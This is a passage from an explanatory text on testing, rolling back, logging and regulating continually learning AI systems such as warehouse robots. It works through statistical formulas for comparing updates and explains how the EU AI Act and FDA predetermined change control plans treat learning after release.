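The uncertainty grows quickly with the number of steps in an attempt, because the weight of the whole attempt is the product of the weights of its steps. Two steps with a weight of 5 give 25, and ten give almost 10 million. Even small differences between the policies accumulate. Suppose that at every step the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each step's weight is then 1.2 or 0.8, and each step divides the effective number of attempts by 1.04. For attempts of 100 steps, 10,000 logged attempts are worth about 200 fresh ones. For the roughly 240 choices in AGIBOT's four-minute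 tasks, they are worth less than one, and a few attempts with enormous weights determine the result.

Engineers can cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old policy. They can also combine the weights with a model of the rewards. For a single step, the combined estimate is the average over the log of

model's prediction for the new policy + weight × (actual reward − model's prediction for the logged action)

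Statisticians call this doubly robust, because the estimate is right on average if either the model or the logged probabilities are right. On long tasks the model usually has to bootstrap, so it can have the same errors as the robot's own value estimates.

Weighting the logged data can't make up for actions the old policy never took. A robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate gives every other action a probability of 0, so its logs contain no data on them. To collect that data, the company would have to let the robot vary its choices a little among actions known to be safe. Changes in the warehouse and unrecorded rescues also distort the estimate, because the logged rewards then differ from what the new policy would earn on its own today. Off-policy evaluation is therefore useful for rejecting weak candidates without deploying them, but it is a poor basis for approving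 one.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the current checkpoint docks successfully 95% of the time, and the company wants to notice if an update lowers this to 93%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power). The number of trials for each version is about

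n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.93, this gives

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

One robot would need more than two months to make 2,200 attempts, while 50 robots would need a day and a half. But the formula assumes independent trials, and a robot with a worn wheel, for example, tends to fail repeatedly. If results from the same robot have a correlation of 0.05, 50 robots making 44 attempts each provide about as much information as 700 independent trials. For the same number of trials, using more robots therefore provides more information than running each robot for longer.

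Smaller changes need far more data. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 8,200 trials per version. Rare accidents require an impractical number of trips. If collisions happen once in 10,000 trips, detecting that an update has doubled the rate takes about 235,000 trips per version. If 2,200 trips pass without a collision, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 730. It has to look for such dangers in simulation and staged scenarios, and by counting near misses, which are more common than collisions.

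A small test can also make a bad update look acceptable. With 200 trials per version, the company would miss the fall from 95% to 93% about 87% of the time. If it approves every update that shows no significant fall, running fewer trials lets more bad updates through. A better rule is to approve an update only when the data rule out a fall of more than two points. If the two versions perform equally well, an 80% chance of approval requires about 1,900 trials per version, and fewer trials make approval less likely.

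Picking the best of many candidates causes another error, because the top score tends to be too high, much like the maximum of several value estimates. If ten candidates all have a true success rate of 95% and the company tests each one 500 times, the top score will average about 96.5%. The company should test the winner again on new trials before relying on its score.

### Small losses that add up

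Suppose the company allows each weekly update to have a success rate up to half a percentage point lower than the last, because it can't reliably measure a smaller drop. Ten updates that each lose half a point would all pass, but together they would lower the success rate from 95% to 90%.

With 2,200 trials per version, comparing an update with the previous version detects a half-point fall only about 11% of the time. If every update causes such a fall, the fourth is two points below the original release, and comparing it with that release detects the gap 80% of the time with the same number of trials. After ten updates, detection is nearly certain.

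The company therefore needs to compare each update with a fixed reference as well as the latest version. It should keep the original checkpoint running on a few robots, because its release-day score came from a warehouse with newer floors and fewer pallets. The company also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on any other version. If the layout changes and the original's score drops to 60%, an update that scores 80% is a large improvement but may still be unacceptable.

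Small losses in safety can also add up. If each update makes the robots travel one centimetre closer to people, every update will pass a weekly comparison, but after 30 updates the robots will be 30 centimetres closer. The company should measure these distances on a fixed set of scenarios and limit the total change since release. The trajectory tests that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could help set that limit by showing how far copies of the system tend to drift.

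### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring an old checkpoint immediately removes a bad policy from the robots, but as with tampering, further training on the same replay memory can bring the fault back.

Suppose a faulty sensor at charger 4 recorded failed dockings as successes. Docking there is worth 0.3, and docking at another charger is worth 0.5. If 40% of the stored records for charger 4 are false and show a reward of 1, replay pulls its estimate towards

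0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58

The company restores a checkpoint from before the fault, which has the correct estimate of 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an average mix of records, the estimate passes 0.5 after about 12 updates, and the robots return to charger 4.

The company should therefore pause learning, restore the checkpoint, and remove or correct the affected records before resuming. Deleting every record since the fault began is quick but discards good experience from the other chargers. Engineers can use the time, source and reward rule in each record to remove only those the sensor affected. They also have to restore the target network, because its inflated values would otherwise keep producing bad targets even when the records are clean.

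Behdin and colleagues advise companies that deploy continual learners to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than as separate versions. This suits their aim of updating parameters quickly from feedback, but a company can restore only a version it has saved. Even a system that updates every few minutes should save numbered checkpoints often and keep the approved ones permanently.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent also can't undo the newer version's effects on the world. If a video service restores last month's recommender, its users will still have the tastes that the newer one encouraged.

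To find out why an incident happened, investigators need more than the parameters.

| What to save | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters of each checkpoint, with the target network and the optimiser's state | Rerun the robot's decision, and restart learning from the same point |
| Memory contents, as a log of every record added or removed | Rebuild what the learner could draw on at any moment |
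| Sampling record | See which experiences the learner used, in what order and how often |
| Reward code, with its version and settings | Check whether the rule or the sensor produced a wrong reward |
| Observations, with intended and executed actions | Separate the robot's choices from those of people and safety limits |

The sampling record takes only about 22 megabytes a day at one update per second, with 32 records per batch and eight bytes to identify each record. Without it, investigators who find a false record in the memory cannot tell whether the learner ever sampled it. Even with complete logs, repeating the updates may give slightly different parameters because of rounding, so frequent checkpoints are useful. Some of these files contain personal data, so the company also needs a policy for erasure requests that affect an incident archive.

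### Limits on actions and fallback policies

Some protection has to work before anyone has analysed an update. A limit on actions, placed between the policy and the motors, can provide it. The limit might cap the robot's speed near people, or stop the arm when the force at the wrist is too high, as in the waste-sorting project. The learner can't change the limit, so it applies to every policy, good or bad.

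A safety limit covers only what its designers thought to measure. For example, a robot that parks in front of a fire exit may obey every rule about speed and force. A limit on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many steps, and a limit meant to protect people fails if its sensor doesn't detect them.

Engineers can define safe actions precisely for a robot in a mapped warehouse, but this is much harder for an assistant that writes code or gives advice. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that shielding, which blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule, doesn't transfer cleanly to general-purpose models.

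A fallback policy is a simple, tested policy that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, for example by driving the robot slowly to a parking bay. Its usefulness depends on the monitor, and Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers tune monitors to the version they release. After the system learns more, the monitor may raise alarms about situations the system now handles well, miss a new kind of failure, or never respond to a gradual decline.

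Like any frozen policy, the fallback can become outdated as the robot wears, so the company should test it as regularly as it tests the learner. The tests should include difficult handovers, because the learner may leave the robot at a speed or in a position that the fallback has never encountered.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Many existing and proposed rules assume that a model stops changing once it is released. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that learning after release undermines these rules. An audit shows what a model can do at release, but the model could later gain abilities from work in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory, and a user could permanently weaken its safeguards. Rules that identify powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them would also become less reliable.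 Wilf-Townsend was writing about general-purpose models, and he noted in December 2025 that no laboratory had released one that learns this way. But the EU's AI Act already has rules for systems that keep learning, so it is a good test of his argument.

The Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants and AI safety components in certain regulated products. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's text, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops more broadly, as a model's outputs changing the distribution of the data it later receives. The robot that stopped taking route A after one failure fits this broader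 description, but it is less clear whether its choices count as possibly biased outputs under the Act.

Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life and a statement of its accuracy in the instructions for use. That statement could serve as a fixed reference for judging updates. A company that has declared a success rate of 95% would find it hard to defend a drop to 90%, even if each update lowered the rate only slightly. The article also covers data poisoning and mentions fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness.

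*Article 43* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, adds that the initial assessment must have covered the change.

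No company can list its robot's future parameters in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, offers a more workable reading. Changes in performance from online learning can qualify if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits in the risk assessment. A provider could therefore describe the learning method, the range of permitted behaviour, the tests for each update and the conditions for stopping. A weekly staged release fits this reading well. An agent that updates itself every minute could also fit, but its provider would need strong evidence that learning can't take it outside the limits between tests.

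An update can stay within its own limits and still make another system perform worse. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery. Its provider recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A separate system uses those scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. Because the scores now have a different meaning, that system may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Each provider might comply with the Act while the hospital becomes less safe.

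When a company makes a substantial change to a product, EU product guidance lets it skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. This saves a lot of work when the change is a new motor, but it is hard to show that an update to a neural network leaves any behaviour unaffected, because all behaviours share the same parameters.

A staged release may need legal permission. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It sets separate rules for testing high-risk systems this way. CERRE warns that treating every test outside the lab as a real-world test could heavily burden developers, while a loose reading would weaken the law.

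### Logs, monitoring and the new dates

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 19 generally requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is short for an agent with a long memory, which could replay an experience from last year out of its reservoir after the company has deleted the log of the surrounding events. The articles also don't specifically require a sampling record, so a company could keep the required logs and still be unable to explain what its robot learned.

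Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after release. The recital on monitoring, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, calls this key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to health or property. A slow decline in docking performance would not count as one, so the company's own monitoring has to catch it.

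These high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. Its recitals describe changes to the assessment procedures in Article 43, but not to the exemption for predetermined changes.

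Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published by the time of the update, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore still lack an official standard for showing that a learning system remains robust.

Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This rule is easy to apply to a frozen system, but if a system learns every day, the provider and the regulator could disagree about whether a year of learning has significantly changed its design.

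The warehouse robot is a special case because the amending law moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must now add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on robustness, logging and monitoring, to apply by August 2028. The rules it must reflect do not include Article 43, so manufacturers can't assume that the article's exemption for predetermined changes will carry over.

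The requirements will also cover only high-risk AI. A docking program counts as a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent collisions, but not if it merely saves time. If a single network does both jobs, the company will probably have to treat its docking updates as safety updates too.

### Predetermined plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Manufacturers can already use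 this route, whereas the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply.

The guidance recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether they will be the same on every device or differ between places;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The maker of a heart monitor might plan to retrain its algorithm on recordings from a new sensor. The plan would specify the test data and the lowest acceptable detection rate, and the maker would not release a version that fell below that rate. This resembles the staged release described above, with the criteria fixed before anyone has seen the results.

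The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those people make, so it doesn't rule out continuous learning. But the changes have to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test. Adjusting an alarm threshold between two values could meet that condition, but letting the device learn whatever improves its reward could not, because nobody could test the changes in advance.

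Section 515C also guards against one kind of accumulated drift by keeping a series of small planned changes from becoming the baseline for the next product. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare theirs with the version from before those changes.

### Who answers for what a system learns

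The EU and US rules provide for learning after release, so Wilf-Townsend's argument doesn't apply equally to every learning system. Both sets of rules work best when one organisation controls the learning, can state the limits of that learning and tests each new version. A fleet with one shared policy can meet those conditions. His argument is much stronger for models that learn separately from each user, because no single assessment would cover every version.

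Responsibility is also harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer who takes effective steps to keep a model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and the model gradually learns to discriminate from an insurance agent's everyday use. The insurance agent caused the change without intending it, and probably knows too little about the model to have prevented it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns.

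Under the AI Act, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This makes sense for a company that deliberately retrains a model, but it would be harsh on an insurance agent who only used the product as intended. CERRE sees a related difficulty with AI agents that take on high-risk tasks without anyone choosing to use them that way, since the law depends on a deliberate decision.

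Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, perhaps of each user's copy, and notes that this could intrude on privacy. Regulators could instead limit how developers let their models change. That would leave more of the responsibility with the people who understand the learning method, and it is probably the better option where regulators can enforce the limits. For example, a robot manufacturer could let each warehouse's robots learn new routes while keeping the parameters that control braking fixed, but it would still have to test how the new routes and the old braking work together.
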